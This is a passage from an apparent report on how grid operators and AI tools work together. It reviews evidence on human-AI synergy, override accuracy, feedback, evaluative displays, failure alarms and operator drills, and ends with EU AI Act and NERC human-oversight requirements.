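Some recent experiments did find synergy. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed how 667 people answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then while chatting with one of two older language models. People alone got 55.5% right, GPT-4o alone got 71% and Llama 3.1 8B alone got 39%. Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by about 24 percentage points, and working with Llama raised it by about 16. People improved even on questions the AI could not solve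 alone, so they were not just copying its answers.

Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same analysis to an earlier experiment in which 1,621 people saw an AI's recommendation and explanation but could not reply. On every question the AI got wrong, people who saw its advice did worse than people working alone. GridOptions also gives one-way advice, so it may carry the same risk. But the two experiments used different tasks and different AI, so conversation may not fully explain the difference in results.

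### When does overriding the AI help?

A short calculation explains much of this pattern. It uses three quantities:

- *a* is the AI's accuracy, the share of cases it gets right.
- *c* is the share of the AI's errors that the operator corrects.
- *w* is the share of the AI's right answers that the operator spoils by overriding them.

The team is right when the AI is right and the operator leaves its answer alone, or when the AI is wrong and the operator corrects it:

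team accuracy = a(1 − w) + (1 − a)c

The AI alone has an accuracy of a. Subtracting a from the team's accuracy leaves (1 − a)c − aw, so the team beats the AI only if the share of answers the operator corrects, (1 − a)c, is greater than the share they spoil, aw. For synergy, the team must also beat the operator working alone.

| AI's accuracy (a) | Errors corrected (c) | Right answers spoiled (w) | Team accuracy |
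|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.923 |
| 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.860 |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.965 |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.003 | 0.992 |

The operator in the first row is as good at spotting errors and as prone to spoiling right answers as the one in the third. Such an operator improves the results of an AI that is right 90% of the time but worsens those of an AI that is right 99% of the time, because the better AI leaves fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil. With the 99% AI, an operator who corrects half the errors must spoil fewer than about one in 200 right answers for the team to outperform the AI alone.

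The condition can also be written as c/w > a/(1 − a). If the AI is right 90% of the time, the operator must be more than 9 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. If it is right 99% of the time, the operator must be more than 99 times as likely. This offers a second explanation for the losses Vaccaro and colleagues found where the AI was better, since even people who judged the AI's answers fairly well may not have judged them well enough. In the bird experiment, by contrast, accuracy rose from 73% to 90%, so people must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 errors, or 63%, even if they spoiled no right answers.

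*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) provides enough data to do this calculation for a newer model. People recruited online judged 3,957 items, such as whether a statement was true or an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Three people judged each item, and the most common answer counted. Some groups worked without AI help, while others saw three possible answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model, each with a short reason. The table compares their answers with Sonnet's own, per 1,000 items.

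| | People alone | People shown Sonnet's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet right by itself | 653 | 653 |
| Sonnet wrong, people right | 127 | 71 |
| Sonnet right, people wrong | 155 | 107 |
| People right in total | 625 | 617 |

When people saw the suggestions, they spoiled 48 fewer right answers but also corrected 56 fewer errors. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people became much less useful as a check, and the share of Sonnet's errors that they got right fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. The researchers did not design this comparison to establish cause and effect, and they chose tasks that were difficult for AI, so the figures may not apply to other work.

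The calculation counts each answer as either right or wrong. Congestion often has several acceptable remedies, so a TSO would first have to define which ones count as right. It could, for example, accept any remedy that removes the overload without creating another problem or costing much more than the best one.

### When some errors cost more than others

The calculation so far also treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose the AI is right 99% of the time, and the operator corrects half its errors but spoils 2% of its right answers. In 10,000 cases, the operator corrects 50 answers and spoils 198. On accuracy alone, the company should leave the operator out.

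But a spoiled answer might only mean paying a power station to change its output when a free switching step would have worked, while an uncorrected error might cut off power to a town. The operator's review is worthwhile if each corrected error prevents more than about four times the harm that each spoiled answer causes, since 198/50 is roughly 4. At a ratio of 100 to 1, the review is clearly worthwhile even though it lowers accuracy.

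Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that keeping people involved in medical and bail decisions may be sensible if they reduce rare but very harmful errors. But a grid operator who corrects half of the AI's mistakes might catch mostly the minor ones, because a plan with an unnecessary switching step is easier to spot than a plan that fails when a particular transformer trips. A TSO therefore needs to know which errors its operators catch, as well as how many.

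### Can people learn when to override?

An operator can raise c by overriding more often, but this will usually raise w too. To raise c while lowering w, the operator has to get better at telling the AI's errors from its right answers, and most experiments gave people little chance to do so.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human-AI synergy*, reanalyzed the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. In a typical study, people did about 30 trials in one session, with no practice. People learned the correct answer after each case in only 10 of the 74 studies.

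| Conditions | Results | Average g for synergy | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explanations and feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The contrast is largest where the AI explained its answers. An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, but someone who sees how cases turn out can learn which kinds of explanation tend to accompany errors. This account is plausible, but the evidence is limited. The most favourable row rests on 24 results, and its interval includes zero. None of the studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so those who received it may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues say that only such experiments could show that feedback causes synergy.

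Telling people how reliable the AI is may not be enough. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reports experiments in which people decided whether two photographs showed the same person. Telling them the AI's accuracy brought no advantage. People relied on the AI more when they saw how similar it judged the two faces to be, but this did little to help them notice when it was wrong.

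People can also rely on AI too little. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, describes a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. On one measure of accuracy, the AI did better than 78% of them. Yet the radiologists did not improve on average with its help, because they gave its output too little weight. This is the reverse of automation bias, and a company that trained operators only to be sceptical could create the same problem.

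The people who work best with AI are not always the best at the task itself. Riedl and Weidmann estimated people's ability to solve problems alone and their ability to solve them with AI separately, and found a correlation of at most about 0.64. People who were better at working out what the AI knew got more from it, but were no better at solving problems alone. If the same is true of operators, a TSO would have to test them with the tool, because its best troubleshooter may not be its best judge of an AI's advice.

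### Should the operator review the AI or judge separately?

An AI's recommendation influences the judgement of the operator who reviews it. Alternatively, the operator and the AI can work on the problem separately and combine their answers afterwards.

Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, tested this with 2,133 written medical cases. They used 40,762 diagnoses from physicians, who had not seen any AI output, and asked five language models to diagnose the same cases. Each physician or model could rank several possible diagnoses. A diagnosis earned one point for first place, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on. The researchers weighted these points by the source's accuracy on other cases, then added up the points for each diagnosis.

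Suppose the AI has a weight of 1.2 and lists heart failure first and a blood clot second. The physician has a weight of 1 and lists the blood clot first. Heart failure scores 1.2. The blood clot scores 1.6, with 0.6 from the AI and 1 from the physician, so it becomes the combined diagnosis. The physician's choice changes the result because the AI also listed the blood clot. If each had named only one diagnosis, the AI's would always have won because of its higher weight.

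Combining one physician with one model produced better diagnoses than either alone, even though four of the five models were better than the average physician. The combination helped because physicians and models made different errors. Depending on the model, the AI left the correct diagnosis off its list in 34% to 54% of cases, and individual physicians named it in 30% to 38% of those cases. There were thousands of possible diagnoses, so when a physician and a model were both wrong, they seldom chose the same wrong one. Combining their answers therefore tended to give the correct diagnosis more support than any wrong one.

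Trials in which physicians used AI while making their own decisions have been less successful. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested AI as a first or second opinion. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a later study of AI medical opinions, physicians diagnosed better with either arrangement than with conventional resources, but neither was shown to beat the AI alone. *AI Consilium* also describes an earlier trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, pooled studies of clinicians using language models and found that the combination did not consistently beat the AI alone.

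No trial described here compared separate judgements with review on the same cases, so these trials don't establish which is better. Zöller and colleagues combined the answers by computer and did not show the result to a physician for a final decision. Their cases were written descriptions, which editors may have chosen partly for their educational value. Their models date from about 2024, and a stronger AI would leave physicians fewer errors to correct.

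Combining separate judgements has also brought little or no benefit in other work. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had people and GPT-5-mini answer the same questions separately, then used a program to choose between the answers based on each side's confidence. The combination scored 69.3% and the AI alone 68.9%. People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the program could not identify those questions, partly because the AI was often just as confident when it was wrong. Shi and colleagues tried 260 versions of this approach. Even with the best rule for each version, the result was on average 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two sources.

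These participants were members of the public, whereas Zöller and colleagues used physicians, which may explain part of the difference. But the failures also show that although keeping judgements separate preserves the cases in which the person is right and the AI is wrong, someone or something still has to recognise those cases.

Grid control has an advantage here over most of the tasks in these experiments. Grid studies already run on simulation software, as *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) describes. An operator could write down a preferred remedy before looking at the AI's, and the contingency analysis could then test both. If the operator's plan left a line at 92% of its limit after a fault and the AI's left it at 80%, the operator would know that the AI's plan relieved the line more. The operator would still have to judge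 anything the simulation left out.

### Which conditions does grid control meet?

The evidence suggests that five conditions make synergy more likely. TenneT's evaluation of GridOptions measured neither c nor w, so the last column below is inferred from how control rooms work.

| Condition | How a TSO could test it | Does grid control meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Operators and the AI make different errors | Have both solve the same past cases separately, and count those that only one gets right | Probably in part, but both rely on the same measurements and grid model |
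| Operators have information the AI lacks | Record the reason for each override, and check whether it was in the AI's data | Often, for example after a call from a field crew |
| Operators can tell when each is right | Mix good and bad recommendations in a simulator, and measure c and w | In part, because a simulation can test a remedy but not its own input data |
| Operators find out how their decisions turned out | Check whether they see results case by case | Poorly, unless the TSO arranges it |
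| Operators have enough time | Compare the time a proper check takes with the last time to decide | Usually a day ahead, often not in real time |

The second condition may make grid operators more useful than the people in these experiments. In the diagnosis study, physicians and models read the same case descriptions, and Xu and colleagues gave people and AI the same questions. An operator who has just spoken to a field crew may know something the AI does not, though this advantage will shrink as TSOs connect more of their records to their AI tools.

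Offering several options, as GridOptions does, is not enough by itself to meet the third condition. Shi and colleagues looked at cases in which the AI's preferred answer was wrong but another of its three suggestions was right. In two of their task sets, people who picked a suggestion chose the right one only 11% and 16% of the time. They saw the suggestions in random order and did not know which the AI preferred, so they were not just following its ranking. Grid operators could compare calculated line loadings, which should help them, but only when good and bad plans differ in those loadings.

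Feedback is the weakest point, because N-1 security concerns faults that mostly do not happen. Suppose an operator rejects the AI's remedy and chooses one that would fail if a certain transformer tripped. The transformer will almost certainly keep working, so the operator may conclude that the override was right. To give useful feedback, the TSO would have to simulate both remedies the next day with the actual measurements and show the operator how each would have performed under every fault.

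Operators may not reach better answers by taking more time, even when they have it. Shi and colleagues found that some forms of assistance made people much slower without consistently making them more accurate.

A TSO would need many cases to find out whether its own operators and AI achieved synergy. Even if operators reviewed 600 right answers and spoiled none, the company could be 95% confident only that w was below about 0.5%, the limit for an AI that is right 99% of the time. Measuring c is harder, because 1,000 ordinary cases would contain only about ten of the AI's errors. The company could add extra errors in a simulator, but operators who meet an error in every fifth case may look for errors more actively than they would on shift. In the face-matching experiments, making mismatched pairs rarer biased people's answers. A simulator full of errors could therefore give too high a value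 of c, and the company might keep a review step that makes its decisions worse.

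## Which design and training measures keep operators able to step in?

Operators may have to step in because the AI gives wrong advice or stops working. A grid company can prepare them for wrong advice by changing what the AI shows and when. If the AI stops, its screens may go blank too, and operators have to rely on what they know and have practised. Most experiments on these measures tested members of the public on small tasks such as estimating house prices, so the results are only a rough guide to control rooms.

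### Showing evidence instead of a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed "evaluative AI", which gives evidence for and against whichever option the person chooses to examine. It may rule out unlikely options, but it does not have to recommend one. An operator might ask, for example, about splitting a particular substation and learn that this would cut a line's loading after a fault from 104% to 88% but raise a nearby transformer's loading to 97%.

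*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes TenneT's GridOptions as evaluative AI because it shows the case for and against several plans. According to the paper, this reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance on the tool. TenneT's evaluation could not confirm this because it included no bad options.

In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested the idea with 302 people, who judged whether 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The AI was wrong about half of the houses. One group saw the AI's answer and the evidence for it, while another saw evidence on all three price levels but no answer.

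| | AI's answer with evidence | Evidence on every option, no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 73.9% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with the AI when it was right | 17.8% | 24.4% |
| Average time taken | 17.9 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

Whether withholding the AI's recommendation helps depends on how often the AI is right. Without a recommendation, people avoided about 21 more of every 100 wrong answers but rejected about 7 more of every 100 right ones. If an AI were right in 900 of 1,000 cases and these rates stayed the same, withholding its answer would prevent at most 21 errors and add about 59. Accuracy would fall for any AI that was right more than about 76% of the time, although withholding could still be worthwhile if the errors it prevented were much more harmful than the ones it added.

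*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no significant gain. Its 375 participants estimated whether strangers earned more than the median income. Those who could press buttons to see the evidence took 52 seconds per estimate, compared with 41 for those who saw only a recommendation. Only 63% of the people who could open the evidence did so every time. Each person made four estimates, so they had little chance to learn how to use the evidence.

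Evidence can also mislead. For one house in the experiment by Le and colleagues, the evidence pointed strongly to a medium price. Everyone who saw that evidence chose medium, but the right answer was high. On a grid, one wrong weather forecast could distort the evidence on every plan.

An AI recommendation may also change how much evidence people want before they agree to something. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Accuracy was similar with and without recommendations, but people who received them needed less evidence to say the theme was present. People who could only explore the evidence kept roughly the same standard as those without AI, but they took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation. People who knew more about the task were just as affected,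 though none were professionals.

The lower standard did no measurable harm in the experiment, where people working alone were very reluctant to say yes. It could matter more in a control room, because accepting an insecure plan usually does more damage than rejecting a secure one.

The experiment closest to a real-time grid decision gives some support for showing recommendations. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 35 medical professionals 12 simulated trauma cases and little time to decide whether each patient needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. A display that organised the patient's information did not significantly improve their decisions. The same display with a recommendation did, even though some recommendations were wrong, and it took no extra time. Decisions with the two displays did not differ significantly, so the experiment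 does not show that adding the recommendation was better.

For day-ahead planning, a transmission system operator (TSO) has good reason to offer its human operators several plans with evidence on each, since they have time to compare them. When they have only minutes to decide, the TSO has no good evidence for withholding the AI's preferred remedy from them.

### Asking operators to form a view first

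A TSO can also keep the recommendation but delay it. The software might hide its plan until the operator has entered a remedy, or at least marked the substation to look at first. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they can accept advice. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that the recommendations in their study worked this way because they appeared at the end of each case, when many of the professionals had already formed a view.

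According to the earlier research that Mastrianni and colleagues review, people who decide before seeing the AI's recommendation accept fewer recommendations, whether right or wrong. Deciding first therefore reduces over-reliance without necessarily improving decisions. Such measures can also fail. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing measures did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into psychiatric judgements of violence risk.

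Operators may also dislike having to enter a remedy before they see the AI's plan. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that people often found the measures that reduced over-reliance most to be frustrating or cumbersome. An operator in a hurry could type in any remedy just to reveal the plan, without thinking about the problem first.

Time pressure makes it matter more whether people decide before or after seeing the AI's recommendation. In two experiments that Mastrianni and colleagues describe, people with less time were more likely to stick with whatever came first, the AI's prediction or their own decision. In another, people under time pressure answered faster, and about as accurately, when they saw the AI's recommendation first. None of these participants were experts in the task, but the results suggest having operators decide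 first for day-ahead plans, where an extra two minutes does little harm, and not for an overload that leaves eight minutes to decide.

### Warning the operator before the AI fails

RTE has used a public competition, *Learning to Run a Power Network*, to encourage AI that warns operators when it may be unable to cope. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes an edition in which each AI ran a simulated grid for 24 separate weeks. A simulated opponent disconnected a line about once a day. The AI could raise an alarm and name which of three areas it expected trouble in.

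The alarm score for each week depended on whether the grid blacked out:

- If there was no blackout, the AI scored 100, whatever alarms it had raised.
- If there was a blackout after a timely alarm, it scored up to 100.
- If there was a blackout without a timely alarm, it lost 200.

An alarm was timely if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before the blackout. Any later, an operator would have had no time to study the problem. Any earlier, the alarm was too vague to count. The best time was 35 minutes ahead. For an alarm *m* minutes ahead, the published scores fit this formula:

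score = 100 × [1 − ((35 − m)/25)²] × area factor

The area factor was 1 for the right area and 2/3 for a wrong one, so an alarm 45 minutes ahead that named the wrong area scored 100 × (1 − 0.16) × 2/3 = 56. Marot and colleagues print the formula without the square, but the scores they list match the squared version.

False alarms could lower the AI's score only indirectly, by using up an "attention budget" that stood for the operator's limited attention. Each false alarm used one unit. The budget held at most three units and refilled at 1.5 a day, so an AI that had used all three had to wait 16 hours to raise another alarm.

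| | Winner | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks without a blackout | 16 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Blackouts with a timely alarm | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Best timely alarm named the right area | 1 of 5 | 0 of 4 |
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |

The area results, which can be worked out from the scores, are poor, since guessing would have been right about one time in three. At the winner's alarm rate, there would have been roughly 80 alarms over the simulated weeks, or about ten for every blackout. Some of the alarms that weren't followed by a blackout may have been reasonable warnings of problems the AI then solved, but an operator would have had to respond to them all.

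A more capable AI can be harder to predict because it solves the easy problems and fails mainly on the hard ones, which are more difficult to foresee. Marot and colleagues tested a simple rule that raised an alarm when one line was out and another was overloaded. It gave a timely warning in 14 of 24 scenarios when the software running the grid did nothing, but in only 10 when the software searched for remedies. Adding a form of contingency analysis to the rule raised these figures to 21 and 13.

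In the 2023 competition, the AI had to use alerts to indicate whether it could cope with losing a particular line within the next hour. This suits operators better because it resembles the N-1 question they already ask. Alerts made up 25% of the total score under the default weights that RTE (2023) published. Artelys' *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024), a white paper by the winning company, gives the top three entrants' alert scores as 61.13, 48.97 and 46.55 points, which are not percentages of failures foreseen.

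The points also determine how cautious an AI learns to be. RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alertReward* contains a reward for training such AI, separate from the official competition score. After the loss of a line, the default values are:

| | Blackout follows | Grid survives |
|---|---|---|
| AI had warned | +2 | −1 |
| AI had not warned | −10 | +1 |

If the chance of a blackout is *p*, warning earns 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 points on average, and staying silent earns (1 − p) − 10p = 1 − 11p. Warning is better when p is above 1/7, or about 14%. At exactly that risk, six of every seven warnings would be false. If a TSO found this too many, it could change the points, but more blackouts would then occur without a warning.

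The 2021 competition shows how well AI can warn operators but not how well they use the warnings, because no operators took part. Operators might also assume the grid is safe when there is no alarm, but the winning AI raised no timely alarm for three of its eight blackouts.

### Making the operator a director

Mussi and colleagues propose a director role, in which the operator sets goals and limits for AI agents. Their reason is that people who only supervise soon become less vigilant and more tired, and lose skills they do not use. The role would change the operator's normal work, whereas a warning helps only when something is about to go wrong.

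They report no test of the director role, and people who queued tasks in advance in the box-clearing game recovered slowly, which is a reason for caution. If a director tells the AI to keep a region secure until midnight and it stops at ten, the director knows the goal but may not know which breakers have moved.

Directing the AI also creates new work. For example, an operator might tell the AI not to change any power station's output because free switching will be enough. If the weather changes, someone has to remember to lift that restriction, or the AI may keep searching for a switching solution that doesn't exist. A simulator test should therefore compare operators who direct the AI with operators who choose from a list of plans, and measure how quickly each group recovers when the AI stops partway through a task.

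### Displays that make checking easy

A good display can help an operator work out the state of the grid faster before taking over. Mussi and colleagues recommend ecological interface design, which makes the physical limits on safe action visible. They distinguish explanation, which gives the reasons for something the software did, from transparency, which shows what it is doing now. A transparent grid display might show that a coupler must stay open until 8 pm because closing it would leave a line at 112% of its limit after a fault. It would also show the AI's next switching step and the deadline for deciding.

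*AI Watchdog* reports that explanations can make people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. It also cites five experiments, with a total of 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who saw a recommendation with an explanation lowered their standard of evidence by 0.34 on the researchers' scale, compared with 0.19 for people who saw only the recommendation, though the difference could be due to chance.

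In grid control, checking a plan can often be easier than finding one. An operator may need many minutes to find a remedy, but software can quickly show how heavily each line would be loaded after each fault, with and without the AI's plan. Operators can read that comparison faster than they can check several paragraphs from a language model claim by claim.

The comparison will still be wrong if its data are wrong, so the display should show how old the measurements are and which lines the model treats as in service. In 2003, a list of those lines would have given MISO's staff another chance to catch the mistake in their grid model.

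Every addition takes up screen space and attention, and operators already have many screens to watch. Mussi and colleagues mention showing a summary first and the details on request, but in Kornowicz's study, more than a third of the people who had to press a button to see the evidence did not open it every time. Anything an operator must know to take over safely, such as an open coupler or stale data, should stay visible. According to Mussi and colleagues, there is limited evidence that transparency improves response time, workload or awareness, so a TSO should test its own displays.

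### Manual work and failure drills

These designs won't help an operator who has forgotten how to find a remedy. To maintain that skill, a TSO could have operators plan some routine cases by hand on quiet shifts, then compare their plans with the AI's. Contingency analysis would still test whichever plan they used. The main drawbacks are that planning by hand takes time and sometimes produces a slightly worse plan.

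Live practice cannot safely include dangerous failures, so operators also need a simulator. Drills on wrong advice should mix many good recommendations with a few bad ones. One bad plan might rely on a line that is out of service, and another might relieve an overload but leave a town with low voltage. Trainers should record the good advice that operators reject as well as the bad advice they accept, because otherwise operators could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

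Drills on losing the AI should include a switching sequence that stops halfway and a tool that freezes without an alarm while still showing a plausible plan. FirstEnergy's alarm software similarly failed in 2003 without alerting operators. Trainers would measure how long operators took to notice the failure and then to make the grid N-1 secure again. Mussi and colleagues suggest that the simulators researchers use to develop AI could also improve operator training. The simulator used in RTE's competition already disconnects lines at unpredictable times.

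The evidence for practice is mostly indirect. Airline pilots who no longer practised navigating without the flight computer made serious mistakes, though most could still fly well by hand. This suggests that grid operators should practise working out remedies more than entering commands. Practice may help less with attention, since Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency.

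These studies do not establish how often operators need to practise. The 1971 flying experiment found that trainees' cognitive skills had declined after four months, but did not test them sooner. A yearly drill is therefore probably too rare for operators who do no manual work in between. A TSO could find a better interval by testing groups of operators one, two and four months after their last manual work. If operators must apply a remedy within eight minutes and the groups take six, seven and nine minutes on average, four months is too long, and two months may be too long for the slower operators.

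### Which measures have the best evidence?

The ranking below depends on how directly researchers have tested each measure on people and how well their results agree. None of these tests assessed whether the measure helped grid operators recover from an AI failure.

| Rank | Measure | Evidence for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forming a view first | Several experiments found less reliance on wrong advice | People also reject more good advice, and some trials found no benefit |
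| 2 | Evidence on several options | Direct experiments, including one with a clear reduction in over-reliance | Results conflict, and most participants were not experts |
| 3 | Manual work and drills | Skills faded without use in other professions | No tested schedule, and little sign that practice prevents complacency |
| 4 | Displays of limits and plans | Explanations helped when they made checking easy | Limited evidence on performance |
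| 5 | Advance warnings | AI sometimes warned in time in simulations | No operators took part |
| 6 | Director role | Arguments from research on supervision | Its proponents report no test |

A TSO should give practice a higher priority than its rank suggests, because it is the only measure here that still helps when the AI and its displays are unavailable.

### Do these measures waste the time the AI saves?

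A manager could object that there is little point in buying a tool to save time and then asking operators to do some of the work by hand. The cost is real, but it need not cancel the saving. In the earlier staffing example, a tool took over ten of the 12 congestion cases on a shift and cut the operator's work from 180 minutes to 70, saving 110. Suppose the company then adds three measures:

- Operators plan two of the ten cases by hand, at 15 minutes each instead of 4, which adds 22 minutes.
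- They form a view first in the other eight, at two minutes each, which adds 16.
- They do a four-hour drill once every 30 shifts, which averages 8 minutes a shift.

Together these use up 46 minutes of the time saved, leaving 64 minutes. The figures are invented, and a company with an expensive simulator or too few staff to release for training would save less.

The usual reply to the objection is that saving the full 110 minutes was never safe. If the company plans for an operator to take over when the AI fails, then keeping the operator able to do so is part of running the tool. A company that cuts staff to match the full saving may have nobody free to practise.

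This reply justifies only measures that work. If operators who form a view before seeing the AI's advice reject more good suggestions without catching more serious errors, the company should drop that step and save the 16 minutes. The reply also doesn't apply where a person could never act in time, such as when a relay clears a short circuit. There the company needs an automatic backup, and should spend the training time on failures that leave operators enough time to act.

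## Who must have the final say, and can they exercise it?

From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require human oversight of some AI used in electricity supply. North American standards require operators to be trained and certified, whatever software they use. Neither European nor North American rules require an operator to approve everything that software does on a grid. Both let the grid company decide how many recommendations an operator handles and how much time the operator has to check each one, and these decisions largely determine whether the operator can refuse one.

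### Which grid tools does the AI Act cover?

The AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. In electricity, these are AI systems intended as safety components in running the supply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, defines a safety component as one meant to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or one whose failure would endanger them. Software used solely for non-safety aspects of optimisation or convenience does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

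A congestion tool is hard to classify under this definition. It optimises the grid's layout, but a bad layout could turn one fault into a blackout. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI* (2026), published two months before the amendment, count only systems that directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and only where a member state has designated the company using them as critical.

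| Use of AI in electricity supply | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
| Detecting anomalies to support decisions on critical functions, such as grid stability | Yes |
| Protecting a site's perimeter with cameras, radar and drone controls | Yes |
| Warning the control room of a likely outage, as one precaution among several | No |
| Flagging anomalies in operating data for an operator to check | No |
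| Forecasting demand | No |
| Forecasting imbalances, even where errors could affect grid stability | No |

The first and fourth examples are hard to tell apart, because an operator who checks an anomaly is often deciding about grid stability. The Commission excludes the outage warning partly because the software does not act and only adds to the operator's options. By that reasoning, TenneT's GridOptions would probably fall outside the high-risk category. A tool that picks a remedy when eight minutes remain is harder to classify, especially if the operator has no other way to find one in time. In its guidelines, the Commission also tells companies to consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm.

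Leaving the decision to an operator does not necessarily keep a system out of the high-risk category. The law firm Cuatrecasas points out that under the guidelines, classification depends on the system's intended purpose, even if a person is involved. The Act exempts some systems that only prepare material for a human assessment, but the Commission would not extend this exemption to a system that recommends a specific course of action.

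These guidelines are still a draft. The European Commission notes that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. If the narrow view prevails, the Act's oversight duties will not apply to many advisory tools, even though those tools depend on an operator to catch their mistakes.

The amendment postponed the duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as electricity supply. Systems already in service by then must comply only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A privately owned grid company could therefore install a tool in November 2027 and run it unchanged for years without meeting the requirements. Companies that regularly retrain a model on new grid data will need to know whether retraining counts as a significant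 change.

### What must human oversight include?

Article 14 of the Act requires the provider (the company that develops a high-risk system) to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations and watch for unexpected performance. They must also be able to interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system in a safe state. A separate article requires the deployer, which here would be the TSO, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

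On a grid, a stop button needs careful design. If an operator stops a 12-step switching sequence after step seven, the substation may be less secure than it was before the sequence or would have been after it. The provider and the TSO would have to identify the steps at which the software can safely halt, and program it to continue to the next safe step or return to the previous one.

Article 14 also names automation bias, requiring providers to enable overseers "to remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely too much on the system. This requirement is modest, given that Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent the bias. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes. For example, a provider can put a warning on the screen, but the TSO decides whether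 the person reading it also has to look after a second region.

Inspectors will find it difficult to judge whether oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) says that traditional compliance tests cannot easily handle this requirement. An inspector can press the stop button to see whether the software stops, but learning whether operators would press it in time requires giving them bad recommendations in a simulator and recording what they do.

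### What do North American rules require?

NERC's mandatory standards regulate grid companies and their staff, not the design of AI. The standard on transmission operations, TOP-001, requires each company to keep its area reliable through its own actions or by issuing operating instructions. NERC defines an operating instruction as a command by operating personnel, so an AI's recommendation becomes an operating instruction only when a person issues it. The company's own actions can include automatic ones, so the standard does not ban automation.

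Two other standards cover competence. PER-003 requires companies to staff real-time posts that involve reliability tasks with NERC-certified operators. PER-005 requires companies to run a systematic training programme and verify that each operator can perform their assigned reliability tasks. When a company changes or adds a task, it has six months to repeat the verification. An AI tool that takes over the search for remedies could well trigger this check, but six months is a long time for operators to supervise a new tool before anyone has to confirm that they can.

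These standards do not specifically guarantee that an operator can overrule an AI. NERC's 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations recommends that the operator have the final input on actions that AI generates, but the paper is guidance. A company that let software act alone would not break a mandatory standard merely by departing from it.

New York's regulator is still finding out what AI its utilities use. According to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, the state's Public Service Commission opened an inquiry on 17 September 2026 and gave electricity, gas and water utilities 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations. They must also disclose their policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with accepted frameworks for governing AI. The order starts with this inventory and does not specify who should have the final say. The commission's definition of AI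 includes systems that make predictions or recommendations, so it would cover advisory tools that the EU's draft guidelines would leave out.

### When is approval more than a click?

An operator who approves a recommendation needs enough time to check it, information about the grid and the tool, the competence to judge both, and real freedom to refuse. The rules cover some of these conditions better than others.

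| Condition | EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | NERC's mandatory standards |
|---|---|---|
| Time | No minimum time for a check | No minimum time for checking an AI's advice |
| Information | Overseers must be able to understand the system and interpret its output | Companies must monitor and assess the grid, with no specific duty to explain an AI's advice |
| Competence | The deployer must assign competent, trained people | Certificates, training and checks of each operator's ability |
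| Freedom to refuse | Overseers must be able to disregard or reverse the output | No specific right to overrule software |

The missing condition is time, and a shortage of it can undermine the others.

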